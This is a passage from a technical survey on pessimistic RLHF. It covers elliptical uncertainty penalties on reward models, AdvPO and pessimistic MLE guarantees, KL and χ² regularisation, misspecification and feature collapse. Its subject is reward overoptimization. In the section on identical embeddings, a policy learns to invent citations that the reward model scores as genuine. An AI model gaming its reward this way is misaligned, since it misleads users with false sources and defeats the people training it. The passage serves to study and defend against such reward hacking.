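In ordinary RLHF, subtracting the average reward of a fixed set of reference responses does not change the best policy, because that average does not depend on the policy. With a worst-case head, the subtraction does change the best policy, because the references enter g and so help determine which head is worst.

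Without references, g also includes the part of the embeddings that depends only on the prompt, which comparisons cannot measure. The penalty is then large but has little influence on training, because the worst head mostly changes a weight that doesn't affect the choice between responses. For a policy displaced by (0,1) in the example above, the worst head lowers that response's reward by 0.447ρ. Adding a shared component with a width of 10 raises w(g) from 0.447 to 10.01, and the reduction due to the second coordinate falls to 0.020ρ.

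If the references are samples from the initial policy and the ellipsoid contains the true head, maximising the objective also cannot lower the true average reward. The initial policy has g = 0 and a KL divergence of zero, so its objective is zero, and the policy that maximises the objective must score at least zero. The final policy's true average reward therefore exceeds the initial policy's by at least β·KL. Xiong and colleagues point out that this holds however poor the data coverage is. The argument fails for the per-response penalty because individual samples from the initial policy differ from their average, so even the initial policy incurs a penalty.

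In their simulated experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the preferred response from each comparison as the reference. This sets a higher standard than the initial policy's own outputs, but the policy may be unable to match it, in which case an objective of zero is not guaranteed. They found larger gains on a summarisation dataset with good references than on a dialogue dataset where the references varied in quality. Their formal argument requires references with a positive average true reward. That condition has no fixed meaning for a reward model trained on comparisons, because the data does not determine the zero point of the reward scale.

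### Reward rescaling and the KL term

Many PPO implementations divide rewards by their running standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues found that this standard deviation kept rising during training, so the rewards shrank and learning slowed. They removed the division, but then the penalty made the rewards smaller, which acted like a lower learning rate. To restore the original scale, they multiplied the penalised reward by a factor computed from the running means of the rewards before and after subtracting the penalty.

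A scaling factor computed as the mean reward before the penalty divided by the mean after it changes when a constant is added to every reward, even though this changes no preference. If the mean is 2 before the penalty and 0.5 after it, the factor is 4. Adding 10 to every reward makes the means 12 and 10.5 and reduces the factor to 1.14. The factor also grows without limit as the penalised mean approaches zero, and it would reverse the ranking of responses if that mean turned negative. A ratio of standard deviations is unaffected by added constants and cannot be negative, but it also grows large if the penalised rewards barely vary.

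Rescaling also weakens the KL term. Multiplying the penalised reward by 4 while leaving β at 0.05 leads to the same policy as keeping the reward and lowering β to 0.0125. A developer who compares runs with different radii should either rescale β along with the reward or report each run's KL divergence. Otherwise, a difference between runs could come from either the penalty or a looser KL constraint.

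The KL term discourages responses that were rare under the initial policy, even if annotators compared many like them. It does little to discourage common responses that are unlike anything in the comparisons, which the elliptical penalty does discourage. Yu and colleagues similarly object that methods which only keep the selected responses close to the initial distribution penalise all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

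The penalty and the KL divergence also scale differently with distance. If the policy moves twice as far in the same direction, its estimated gain θ̂·g and its penalty ρ·w(g) both double. So if a small step in some direction is worth taking, a larger one is too, and the penalty affects the direction the policy moves in more than the distance. The KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance for small shifts, so it eventually outweighs the gain. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0 in their simulations to provoke as much overoptimization as possible.

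How much the penalty adds to the KL term depends on where the comparisons came from. The following is a new calculation, not a published result. Suppose that each of n comparisons is between two independent samples from the initial policy, and let C be the covariance of that policy's embeddings around each prompt's mean. M is then about 2nC, ignoring λ. If the embeddings are roughly Gaussian, shifting their mean by g requires a KL divergence of at least ½gᵀC⁻¹g. Since w(g)² is about gᵀC⁻¹g/(2n),

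w(g) ≤ √(KL/n)

With 60,000 comparisons and a KL divergence of 10, the width is at most 0.013. Even at a radius of 3.9, the largest that Zhang and colleagues tried, the penalty is at most 0.05, whereas the KL term with β = 0.05 is 0.5. Individual responses have much larger widths, typically √(d/2n) = 0.18 for d = 4,096. But if the embeddings are spread evenly across all directions, nearly all of that width is the same for every response and doesn't affect their ranking.

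In this setting, either penalty with a tuned radius adds little beyond the KL term. It adds more when the comparisons come from other models, as they do in many public datasets, because the data may then poorly cover the directions the policy can reach with little KL divergence.

### Adding the width to explore

When the developer can collect new labels during training, the same formula works as a bonus. In the online version of Xiong and colleagues' method, one policy maximises the estimated reward, a second favours responses whose embeddings differ from the first's in poorly covered directions, and annotators compare the two policies' responses. More recent work takes the features from the language model's hidden states. Tuyls and colleagues compute a novelty bonus for reinforcement learning using a matrix built from a group of answers to the same problem, so the bonus favours answers unlike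 the others. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) computes the width of each response pair from all past comparisons and adds it to the estimated reward gap in the training objective. It replaces the theoretical radius with a constant divided by the median width of past pairs, which keeps the typical bonus the same size throughout training. With a fixed radius, the bonus would shrink as data accumulates.

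## What pessimistic RLHF theory guarantees, and under which assumptions

Without its KL term, AdvPO's objective is essentially pessimistic MLE (maximum-likelihood estimation), an algorithm that Zhu and colleagues had analysed the year before. They proved that the policy it returns performs nearly as well as any policy that the comparisons cover well. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, knew of no earlier guarantee for learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons. Later theorems relax some of Zhu and colleagues' assumptions but keep the structure of their proof.

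### The algorithm and its proof

Pessimistic MLE has four steps:

1. Fit the head θ̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, among heads of length at most B.
2. Compute M from the embedding differences, and choose a radius ρ for which the ellipsoid contains the true head θ* with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. For a policy π, let g_π be the mean embedding of its responses over all prompts, minus a fixed reference vector. Compute the lower bound L(π) = θ̂·g_π − ρ·w(g_π).
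4. Return the policy π̂ with the highest lower bound.

Let J(π) = θ*·g_π be the policy's true average reward relative to the reference. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ρ·w(g_π)

The proof is the same as in the opening section, with a policy's mean embedding in place of a single option. If the ellipsoid contains θ*, then J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π) ≥ J(π) − 2ρ·w(g_π).

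### Why only the comparison policy needs coverage

The bound does not include the width of π̂. This is useful because π̂ depends on the same data as the errors in θ̂, so we can't know in advance how well the data will cover it. The comparison policy π is fixed beforehand, and the coverage condition is that w(g_π) is small. This requires the data to cover only the mean embedding well, not each response.

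The theorem also holds for all comparison policies at once, so J(π̂) is at least the largest value of J(π) − 2ρ·w(g_π) among them. A policy that isn't the best can give the strongest guarantee. Suppose ρ = 1, the best policy has a true reward of 1.0 and a width of 0.5, and a slightly worse one has a reward of 0.8 and a width of 0.05. Comparing π̂ with the best policy guarantees that it earns at least 0, while comparing it with the slightly worse one guarantees at least 0.7.

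With theoretical radii, the guarantee is weak for realistic datasets. The radius from the previous sections is about 58 for data that occupies roughly 100 directions, with heads and embeddings of length at most 1. If 60,000 unit-length comparisons cover those directions evenly, a policy displaced by one unit has a width of 0.041, and the theorem limits the loss to 4.7, which is weaker than the limit of 2 already implied by the assumed lengths. The theorem's bound falls below 2 at about 340,000 comparisons and reaches 0.2 at about 34 million.

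### An example in which maximum likelihood fails

Zhu and colleagues use a four-action bandit, with actions called A to D here, to show that the penalty can matter. The true head is (−1, 0.1, 0.9), so D is the best action. Annotators compare A with B many times and B with C only once.

B is worse than C by one unit of reward, but under the Bradley–Terry model it has a 27% chance of winning their one comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives the first coordinate a positive weight, and no other comparison in the data provides evidence against that weight. The table shows this case for 10,000 comparisons of A with B, λ = 1, B = 2 and ρ = 5, assuming the weight on the second coordinate is exactly right. This value of ρ is large enough for the ellipsoid to contain the true head.

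| Action | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,1,0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 0.707 | −2.08 |
| B | (1,0,0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 0.707 | −2.18 |
| C | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0,1,0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.05 |

Choosing the option with the highest plain estimate gives A, which is 1.0 worse than D, while choosing the one with the highest lower bound gives D. More comparisons of A with B do not improve the choice based on the plain estimate, so its expected loss stays near 0.27 however large the dataset gets. Zhu and colleagues prove a weaker bound, that this loss is at least 0.1. The loss of pessimistic MLE shrinks like 1/√n.

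Two common forms of regularisation don't fix the problem with the plain estimate either. A ridge penalty with λ = 1 lowers the first weight from 1.36 to about 0.40, but A still ranks first. A KL term with β = 0.05 and a uniform initial policy leaves A with 88% of the probability and B with 12%.

The algorithm chooses D even though no annotator saw it. The comparisons of A with B measure the value of the second coordinate, and the linear model assumes that the coordinate has the same value in D. The estimate for D would be wrong if the second coordinate were worth something different when the first is zero.

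Zhu and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better in general. They construct d/3 prompts with three responses each, where one of the two contenders for best response appears in few comparisons, so any learner has to guess on many prompts. The resulting minimum loss matches the theorem's dependence on the width, the dimension and the number of comparisons. But the rewards in this construction are small, so it does not show that the radius has to grow exponentially with the size of the rewards.

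### What the proof assumes

| Assumption | What it does in the proof | Does a deployed reward model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is exactly linear in known, fixed embeddings | Guarantees that a true head θ* exists | No. Training changes the embeddings, and perhaps no head reproduces people's preferences |
| Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model | Makes the label errors average to zero at θ* | Roughly at best |
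| Embeddings and the true head have bounded length | Keeps the slope of the sigmoid above γ | Developers can measure embeddings but have to assume a limit for the true head |
| Labels did not influence the choice of pairs or the embeddings | Lets independent label errors cancel | No, if the same comparisons trained the lower layers |
| The optimiser finds the policy with the highest lower bound | Makes L(π) − L(π̂) at most zero | No, but the cost is limited |

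Departures from the Bradley–Terry model can cause errors that more data doesn't remove. In simulated experiments, Zhang and colleagues mislabel 30% of the pairs at random. If that means flipping the label, a response that is better by 3 units of reward wins 68% of its comparisons instead of 95%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited data with these labels would learn a gap of 0.76 instead of 3. The theoretical radius accounts for the random variation in labels expected under a correct model, so it does not include this shrinkage.

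The fourth assumption is the easiest to satisfy. A developer can train the network on one part of the comparisons, freeze it, and use the rest to refit the head and compute M. The embeddings are then fixed before the second set of labels is used. This leaves less data for each step, and the reward must still be linear in those embeddings.

If PPO optimises imperfectly and returns a policy whose lower bound is ε below that of the comparison policy, the bound on the loss increases by ε, to 2ρ·w(g_π) + ε. A developer can calculate ε if the comparison policy is available, such as an earlier checkpoint, but not if it is the unknown best policy.

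The theorem also assumes a single distribution of prompts throughout. If users ask different questions from those in policy training, g_π changes and the bound no longer applies to their prompts.

### Adding the KL term

Xiong and colleagues extend the theorem to the objective that developers actually use, in which J(π) also subtracts β times the KL divergence from the initial policy. They keep the linear reward and the same form of radius. For the policy-level penalty, the bound is again 2ρ·w(g_π). For the per-response penalty, it is

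J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ρ·E_π[w] − β·KL(π‖π̂)

where E_π[w] is the average width of the comparison policy's responses. This coverage condition is stricter, since displacements no longer cancel. In return, the theorem says something about the policy itself. The optimal policy π* cannot lose to π̂, so the left side is at least zero for π = π*, and KL(π*‖π̂) is at most 2ρ·E_π*[w]/β.

The KL term also allows a better bound when errors are small. The following is a new calculation. Let Δ be the amount by which the penalised reward understates the true reward of a response. If the ellipsoid contains the true head, Δ is between 0 and 2ρ·w. Under the KL-regularised objective, any policy loses exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. The per-response penalty produces a policy proportional to π*·exp(−Δ/β), and because Δ is never negative, the divergence of that policy from π* is at most E_π*[Δ²]/(2β²). Therefore

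J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ρ²·E_π*[w²]/β

With β = 0.05 and ρ·w = 0.01 for every response, this gives 0.004, compared with 0.02 from the first term of Xiong and colleagues' bound. The squared version is smaller whenever ρ·w is below β. It also shrinks like 1/n as data accumulates, instead of 1/√n. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove a 1/n rate for general reward functions in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2025), also using a pessimistic reward and the coverage of one policy.

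This argument requires pessimism. An unpenalised reward is too high for some responses, so Δ is negative for them and π̂ gives them extra probability. The bound would then have to include the squared errors on the responses that π̂ favours, which the data may not cover.

### Reward functions that are not linear

Zhan and colleagues replace the linear reward model with any class of reward functions, such as all the functions a neural network can represent as its weights vary. They assume only that the class contains the true reward and that rewards are bounded. Their algorithm keeps every function whose log-likelihood on the comparisons is within ζ of the maximum. It then scores each policy by its average reward minus that of a reference distribution of responses, using the kept function that makes this difference smallest, and picks the policy with the highest score.

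For a linear reward, the loss near θ̂ rises by about ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂), so this set is approximately an ellipsoid around θ̂ with radius √(2ζ), measured with the weighted Hessian H instead of the unweighted M.

In place of the width, Zhan and colleagues define a coverage coefficient. Take a reward function from the class and compute its error on the comparison policy's average advantage over the reference. Divide that by its root-mean-square error on the training pairs. The coefficient C is the largest such ratio in the class, or zero if all of them are negative. It is infinite if some function fits every training pair perfectly and still misjudges the comparison policy. The theorem bounds the loss by a constant times

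(C/γ)·√(log(N/δ)/n)

where γ is again the smallest slope of the sigmoid and N measures the size of the class. For linear rewards, log N is about d, and the result matches Zhu and colleagues' up to logarithmic factors. Standard estimates of log N for neural networks grow with the number of weights, so a reward model with seven billion weights and 60,000 comparisons gets no useful guarantee.

The other obstacle is computation. Finding the worst reward function for a policy means training an adversarial reward model under a constraint on its likelihood, and the policy changes at every step. Zhan and colleagues call this problem computationally hard in general and suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty.

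Zhu and colleagues took a different approach to nonlinear rewards, using the gradient of the reward with respect to its parameters as the feature vector. This adds a term to their squared radius proportional to the reward's curvature in those parameters. When M is averaged over the data, the term stays constant as the number of comparisons grows. They leave open whether a better proof could make it vanish.

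Zhan and colleagues also show that step-by-step coverage, which theory for ordinary offline reinforcement learning often assumes, is not enough when labels are for whole sequences. For some problems with good step-by-step coverage, no algorithm learns a good policy from any amount of data. In text, this kind of coverage would mean that the new policy never makes any token (a word or part of a word) much more likely in its context than the policy that wrote the training responses. It fails for long responses because small differences multiply. If each of 500 tokens is at most 1.05 times as likely under the new policy, the whole response can still be 40 billion times as likely. A linear reward avoids this problem because coverage then depends on the response's embedding, not its probability.

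### Pessimism without an ellipsoid

Turning the likelihood constraint into a penalty leads to a surprisingly simple training method. Zhihan Liu and colleagues derive it in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024). The adversary may choose any reward function r, but pays for a poor fit to the comparisons. The policy maximises the lowest value of

ℓ(r) + η·(E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β·KL)

where ℓ is the Bradley–Terry loss, E_ref averages over reference responses and η sets the strength of the adversary. Liu and colleagues show that the order of the two optimisations can be reversed, so that the policy responds to a given r. The best response π_r is proportional to the initial policy π₀ times exp(r/β), which means that r equals β·log(π_r/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this for r cancels the constants and leaves

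ℓ(r) − ηβ·E_ref[log π_r] + a term that does not depend on r

When r is written in terms of the policy, ℓ is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The other term is the ordinary supervised loss on the reference responses. Pessimism therefore amounts to also training the policy to imitate the reference responses, which requires no stored matrix. A developer still has to tune η, and the method provides no error bar for an individual response.

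*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang et al., 2024) attributes overoptimization in DPO to KL divergence being too weak a penalty. It adds the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each response's probability, weighted by the initial policy. The resulting guarantee again requires coverage of only the comparison policy.

The χ² divergence is closely related to the elliptical width. Suppose each response has its own axis and each of n comparisons is between two independent samples from the initial policy. Ignoring λ, the width of a policy's mean displacement is then exactly √(χ²/(2n)). In this setting, a χ² penalty therefore serves the same purpose as the policy-level elliptical penalty without requiring the matrix.

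The χ² divergence can be much larger than the KL divergence. If training raises one response's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5, the KL divergence is 3.9 and the χ² divergence is about 2,500. In a dataset of 60,000 comparisons, that response appears only about 12 times, and the policy's width is 0.144. The previous section derived √(KL/n) as an upper limit on the width, but here it gives only 0.008. The limit fails because it assumed roughly Gaussian embeddings, and a rare response with its own axis makes their distribution far from Gaussian.

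### AdvPO's Theorem 3.1

Zhang and colleagues aim to justify a last-layer width for a reward model whose lower layers are also trained. They assume that the network is infinitely wide and that its neural tangent kernel matrix is positive definite. Under their theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in any response's reward is at most ρ·w(e(x,y)) plus a constant.

The proof has one part about the head and one about the layers below it. The part about the head fails for the pooled matrix, as the section on computing the width showed. It also uses the smallest slope of the choice probability over heads within distance 1 of the true head θ*, which assumes that θ̂ is within that distance. This assumption fails in the four-action example, where θ̂ is 3.3 away from θ*.

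For the lower layers, the proof writes the true reward as

r*(x,y) = θ*·e(x,y) + s(x,y)

where s is the part that the lower layers contribute and the current embedding does not capture. Zhang and colleagues bound the size of s by a constant c and then drop c, on the grounds that it is the same for all responses. But only the upper limit is the same for all responses. The term s itself contains the gradient of the embedding, which varies from one response to the next.

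Dropping c does not change which policy the algorithm selects, because subtracting the same number from every lower bound leaves their order intact. It does change what the selection guarantees. If |s| is at most c everywhere, s can raise the comparison policy's true reward by c and lower that of π̂ by c, so the bound becomes

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ρ·w(g_π) + 2c

Suppose that c = 0.3 and two responses have estimated rewards of 1.2 and 1.0. Their true rewards could be 0.9 and 1.3, and if their widths are equal, no choice of radius would correct the ranking. New comparisons shrink the widths but not 2c, because the theorem does not imply that c decreases with more data.

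The proof gives no value for c, and the infinite-width limit gives little reason to expect a small one. In that limit, every layer of weights in a fully connected ReLU network contributes equally to the kernel value of an input with itself. With 32 hidden layers, the head contributes 1/33 of that value. A transformer has a different architecture, so the share will differ, but the theorem's assumptions give no reason to think most of the uncertainty is in the head.

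The assumptions also fit reward models poorly in other ways. The proof bounds the gradient of the embedding for weights drawn at random from a Gaussian, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained language model. Zhang and colleagues reply that earlier work has applied the neural tangent kernel to language models under similar assumptions, with good results. That supports the linear approximation during fine-tuning but does not establish the size of c. The kernel argument also guarantees that some weights reproduce the true reward, but only on a finite list of inputs. One of their simulated training runs takes 1,500 steps with 64 responses each, so the list would need to include up to 96,000 responses that did not exist when the reward model was trained.

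Finally, the theorem bounds the error in a single response's reward, but comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so a valid version needs a reference response. If the matrix were built from embedding differences and the radius were large enough for the confidence region to contain the true head, Xiong and colleagues' policy-level theorem would apply to AdvPO, with the 2c added to the bound for any part of the reward that is not linear in the embeddings.

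## What fails when the last-layer features are learned

The guarantees for pessimistic RLHF assume a fixed embedding, but reward training usually changes the embedding along with the head. This can make the elliptical width misleading in four ways. The network can fit its features to noise in the labels. The true reward can have a part that no head on the learned features can express. The encoder can give an exploit the same embedding as an ordinary response. And after retraining, the stored matrix can still be based on the old features.

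### Using the same comparisons twice

The confidence radius relies on label errors cancelling out, but when the network learns its features from those labels, the embedding differences can become correlated with the errors and keep them from cancelling.

In an extreme case, annotators flip a coin for each of 60,000 comparisons, so all true reward differences are zero. A network large enough to memorise the labels can map every chosen response to a feature value of 1 and every rejected one to 0. Every feature difference is then 1, and with λ = 1 the width for a unit difference is 0.004. The fitted head weight is about 8.8 instead of zero, so the error bar would need a radius of about 2,160 to cover the error.

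Milder selection also breaks the bound, as in the lucky-action problem but with features in place of actions. Suppose training picks, from a million candidate features unrelated to the true reward, the one that best predicts the labels. Its estimated weight will typically be about 5 standard errors from zero. A 95% interval that treats the feature as chosen in advance extends only 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it will typically exclude the true weight, which is zero.

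Double use widens the gap between training loss and held-out loss. By Akaike's result, a correct model with fixed features and d weights, fitted to n comparisons, has an expected gap of about d/n per comparison. For d = 4,096 and n = 60,000, this is 0.068, and a ridge term makes it smaller. A much larger gap means that the lower layers have also fitted the labels. In the coin-flip example, the training loss is close to zero and the held-out loss is at least 0.69.

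Sample splitting restores the independence that the bound needs but widens the error bars. In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues split their preference data in half, but they use one half to train the reward model and the other to train the policy, so the same comparisons determine the features, the head and the matrix. Their dialogue dataset has about 170,000 comparisons. The reward model gets half of these, 76,500 for training and 8,500 for validation. If unit-length differences cover 4,096 directions evenly and λ = 1, a unit vector has a width of 0.23 with all 76,500 training comparisons. The width rises to 0.30 if half of the 85,000 comparisons are used to train the features and half to fit the head, and to 0.57 if the head is fitted on the validation set alone.

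A developer could use all the labels by training two networks, each on one half, and fitting each network's head on the other half. But the two embeddings have unrelated coordinates, so the developer cannot add their matrices together and has to run both models on every response. This loses much of the method's advantage over an ensemble. Freezing the pretrained layers and training only the head removes the need to split the labels, if the frozen features predict preferences well enough.

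The infinite-width theory behind AdvPO handles double use by keeping the features so close to their starting point that they barely depend on the labels. A lemma by Xu and colleagues limits the total movement of the lower-layer weights to about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, given the network size, number of rounds and number of gradient steps from their experiments and a failure probability of 5%. Their assumptions also make every embedding exactly zero at the start, so the embeddings stay practically zero throughout and the head explains almost none of the reward. Their experiments used a step size of 10⁻⁵, while the theorem requires one below 10⁻³⁰ if its unspecified constant is 1. The theorem therefore does not explain their empirical results with learned features.

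### Reward that no head can express

Even with fresh labels and frozen features, the true reward may not be linear in the embedding. As in AdvPO's proof, write it as θ*·v + s(v), where s is the part that θ* misses, and suppose that |s| is at most ε everywhere. With numerical rewards and ridge regression, the error in the predicted reward of v is the usual error from noise and shrinkage, plus

Σ sᵢ·vᵀM⁻¹vᵢ − s(v)

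The second term is the missing part of the response's own reward. The first term is new and arises because the missing parts of the training rewards distort the head, which then mispredicts other responses. M contains only features, so the width is the same whether s is zero or large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first term is at most ε√n·w(v). If unit-length features cover d directions evenly, w(v) is about √(d/n), so the distortion can reach about ε√d, which does not shrink as the dataset grows.

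For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 3.2. To cover this worst case, the developer would have to add ε√n to the radius, or about 12 for 60,000 observations. If the missing parts have random signs unrelated to the features, they mostly cancel, and the distortion is typically about ε·w(v), or 0.013.

AdvPO's proof leaves this distortion out, because it derives the confidence region for the head as if the head alone had generated the labels.

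Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied multi-step problems in which linear functions of the features approximate the value of every policy to within a small error ε of order √(H/d), where H is the number of steps. They showed that finding a good policy can still take a number of samples that grows exponentially with H, even when the learner knows exactly how its actions change the environment. They add that learning is efficient if the data distribution is fixed. The difficulty comes from not knowing in advance on which distribution the predictions need to be accurate, and policy training creates the same difficulty for a reward model.

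Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, worked out the bandit case. Their hard example uses many unit-length feature vectors that are nearly orthogonal to each other. One action has a positive reward and all the others have zero. A head that points along the good action's features predicts all the rewards to within ε, so the features look excellent. But observing any other action reveals almost nothing about where the good one is. To find an action within δ of the best, a learner may have to try at least

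½·exp((d − 1)ε²/(8δ²))

actions. For d = 4,096, this is about 10⁵⁵ when δ is 2ε, 390 million when δ is 5ε and 84 when δ is 10ε.

However, about 4d·log log d well-chosen actions, or 35,000 for d = 4,096, are provably enough to predict every reward to within ε(1 + √(2d)), which is 92ε for this d. The action with the highest predicted reward is then at most 183ε worse than the best. Limiting the search to this many actions therefore multiplies the error by a factor on the order of √d, so the features are useful only if ε is small compared with 1/√d.

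Van Roy and Dong object in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) that the hard example uses uninformative features, even though these approximate the rewards accurately in one sense. With sufficiently informative features, a learner can find the rewarding action efficiently. Du and colleagues had already argued that almost every feature extractor admits a hard problem like theirs. The two claims are compatible, since a feature extractor can admit hard problems without making every problem hard. Whether a language reward model faces a hard problem depends on the true reward, which none of these proofs covers.

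This problem will not show up in held-out accuracy. Lattimore and colleagues point out that the average squared error on new data from the training distribution is of order d/n + ε², without the factor of d on ε². A reward model can therefore be accurate on held-out comparisons and still be wrong by many times ε on the responses that a policy finds.

Small misspecification can reverse the sign of an estimated reward, as in this example adapted from Lattimore and colleagues. The true head is (0.5, −0.5), and the training data consists of 39,900 observations of the embedding (0.1, 0) and 39,900 of (0, 0.1). The part of the reward that the linear model misses is −0.1 for the first embedding and +0.1 for the second, so the observed rewards are −0.05 and +0.05 instead of 0.05 and −0.05. With λ = 1, the fitted head is (−0.499, 0.499). A response with embedding (−2, −1) gets an estimated reward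 of 0.50 with a width of 0.11, while the true head gives it −0.50. Because the training embeddings were short, an error of 0.1 in their rewards became an error of 1 for this longer embedding.

The same work proposes fixing this by adding ε Σ|vᵀM⁻¹vᵢ| to the error bar. In the example, this adds 3.0, which is more than enough. For a reward model with 60,000 stored differences of length 4,096, the sum takes about 250 million operations per response and one gigabyte of storage, both trivial compared with what running the model requires. But the developer has to know ε, and Lattimore and colleagues knew of no algorithm with a similar guarantee when ε is unknown and the options change from round to round.

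*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) shows why a learner can't simply discover as it goes along that rewards aren't exactly linear in its features. On a problem with about √T options, where T is the number of rounds, any algorithm that is efficient when rewards are exactly linear will try some poor option only a handful of times. If that option's reward alone is raised until it is the best, the algorithm almost never detects the change, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

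Ghosh and colleagues propose a test for cases where many options deviate from linearity. They sample d + 1 options, use d of them to predict the remaining one, and ignore the features from then on if the prediction fails. A reward model can't ignore the features, since policies rarely produce the same response twice. But a developer can run a similar test by freezing the embedding, training a small nonlinear network on top of it, and checking whether that network predicts held-out comparisons better than the linear head does. If it is clearly better, part of the reward is nonlinear in the features and the linear head doesn't capture it.

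*No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) shows that ordinary LinUCB tolerates misspecification without any change if the linear model's error on each option is at most a small fraction of how much worse that option is than the best one. However, this condition rules out overoptimization by assumption, because the model can never score a worse response above the best one. For example, if a response is 2 units worse than the best, the model's error on it must be less than 2, and its error on the best response must be zero.

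### Different responses with the same embedding

The missing part s matters most when the encoder has discarded the property that determines it. Suppose the citations in the training responses are always genuine, and in 99 comparisons a response with a citation beats one without. The encoder learns a feature that is 1 if there is a citation and 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, a response with a citation has a width of 0.1. Let its estimated reward be 1.5, which is correct for genuine citations. The policy then learns to invent citations, and people would give those responses a reward of −0.5. A response with an invented citation has the same embedding as one with a genuine citation, so its estimated reward is still 1.5 and its width is still 0.1, but the estimate is too high by 2.

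At a radius of 3.9, the top of the range Zhang and colleagues tried, the penalised reward is 1.11, so the exploit still beats an uncited answer with a reward of 0. A radius of 20 would cover the error, but it would also subtract 2 from every genuine citation. The genuine citation can't rank above the invented one at any radius, because their embeddings are identical. More comparisons of the same kind would weaken the penalty, since 9,999 of them would reduce the width to 0.01. Comparisons between genuine and invented citations don't help either while the encoder is frozen, because their embedding difference is zero, so they add nothing to M and contribute no gradient to the head.

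A network can map different responses to nearly the same embedding, which researchers call feature collapse. Preference training does little to prevent this, because the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to an embedding is always parallel to the head θ. The loss pushes chosen and rejected responses apart only along that direction and does nothing to keep responses with the same reward apart.

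Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues demonstrate collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021). They train a classifier on two clusters of points in a plane, then pass a grid of unrelated points through it. An unconstrained network squeezes the grid almost onto a line, so points far from the training data end up next to points close to it. A network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input, separates the classes while keeping the grid spread out.

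The repair limits how much a layer can shrink the distance between two inputs. A residual layer computes x + h(x). If h multiplies distances by at most c < 1, the layer's outputs are at least (1 − c) times as far apart as its inputs. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which combines this constraint with a last layer that approximates a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. In a test with the language model BERT, SNGP was better than other single-network methods at recognising user requests outside the categories it was trained on.

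The guarantee is weak for a deep reward model. Over 32 layers, it allows distances to shrink to 3% of their original size with c = 0.1, and to less than a billionth with c = 0.5. The constraint also preserves distances between inputs rather than differences in quality. An invented citation may differ from a genuine one by a few characters, so even an encoder that preserved distances perfectly could place the two close together. SNGP's language result concerns requests on unfamiliar topics, which are easier to detect than a false detail in a familiar-looking answer.

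In *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (2024), Harrison, Willes and Snoek train the network together with a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights. Their loss needs no sampling, and its computation grows quadratically with the embedding's length. They report better calibration and better detection of unfamiliar inputs than their baselines in regression and classification. For regression, their objective subtracts a term proportional to the squared width at each training example from the usual likelihood. Uncertainty about the head therefore influences the features during training, which may reduce overfitting from double use. But the extra term only lowers the width on training data. It doesn't prevent a genuine and an invented citation from having the same embedding, in which case they would also have the same error bars.

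Gradient features can detect some collapsed properties, as in the earlier example of the small reward model with an unused input. Embeddings from intermediate layers take less compute, and Zhang and colleagues suggest them as future work. A property that the last layer has discarded may still be present a few layers below.

A developer can check for collapse by changing one important property in a set of good responses, such as by replacing a genuine citation with an invented one, and measuring how far the embedding moves. The developer can then train a simple classifier on each layer's embeddings to recognise the property. If the classifier succeeds at a middle layer but fails at the last one, the reward model has discarded the property. This check only works for properties the developer thinks to test, and a policy can find others.

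### A matrix from an older network

Retraining changes the meaning of the coordinates that the stored matrix M refers to. In the two-axis example with M = diag(100, 4), suppose the first coordinate represented accuracy and the second length, and retraining swaps them. The width is now 0.5 for a response that differs from its reference in accuracy, which the data covers well, and 0.1 for one that differs in length, which the data covers poorly.

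Comparing rewards before and after retraining does not reveal the problem, because the embeddings can change while every reward stays the same. This happens, for example, if the network swaps two coordinates of the embedding and the head swaps the matching weights. More generally, retraining can change each embedding e to Ae, for any invertible matrix A, and a matching change to the head keeps the rewards the same. The data part of the feature matrix, M − λI, must then change to A(M − λI)Aᵀ.

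Summing the squared widths of all the training differences detects many stale matrices. When M matches the current features, the sum is at most d, so a larger sum proves that M is out of date. The test can miss a stale matrix, because its sum may also be d or less. In the example, d is 2 and the sum after the swap is 99 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.01 ≈ 24.8, so the test detects the mismatch.

Rebuilding the matrix from all past comparisons solves the problem, but a system that learns continuously may not be able to keep all its data. Riquelme and colleagues also tried a limited memory. *Neural Linear Bandits* (Zahavy and Mannor, 2019) reports that this significantly reduced performance. The algorithm lost what it had learned from the deleted data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

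Zahavy and Mannor's method, likelihood matching, transfers the old uncertainty to the new features. It works as follows:

1. Keep a buffer of recent examples and record the squared width of each under the old features and the old matrix.
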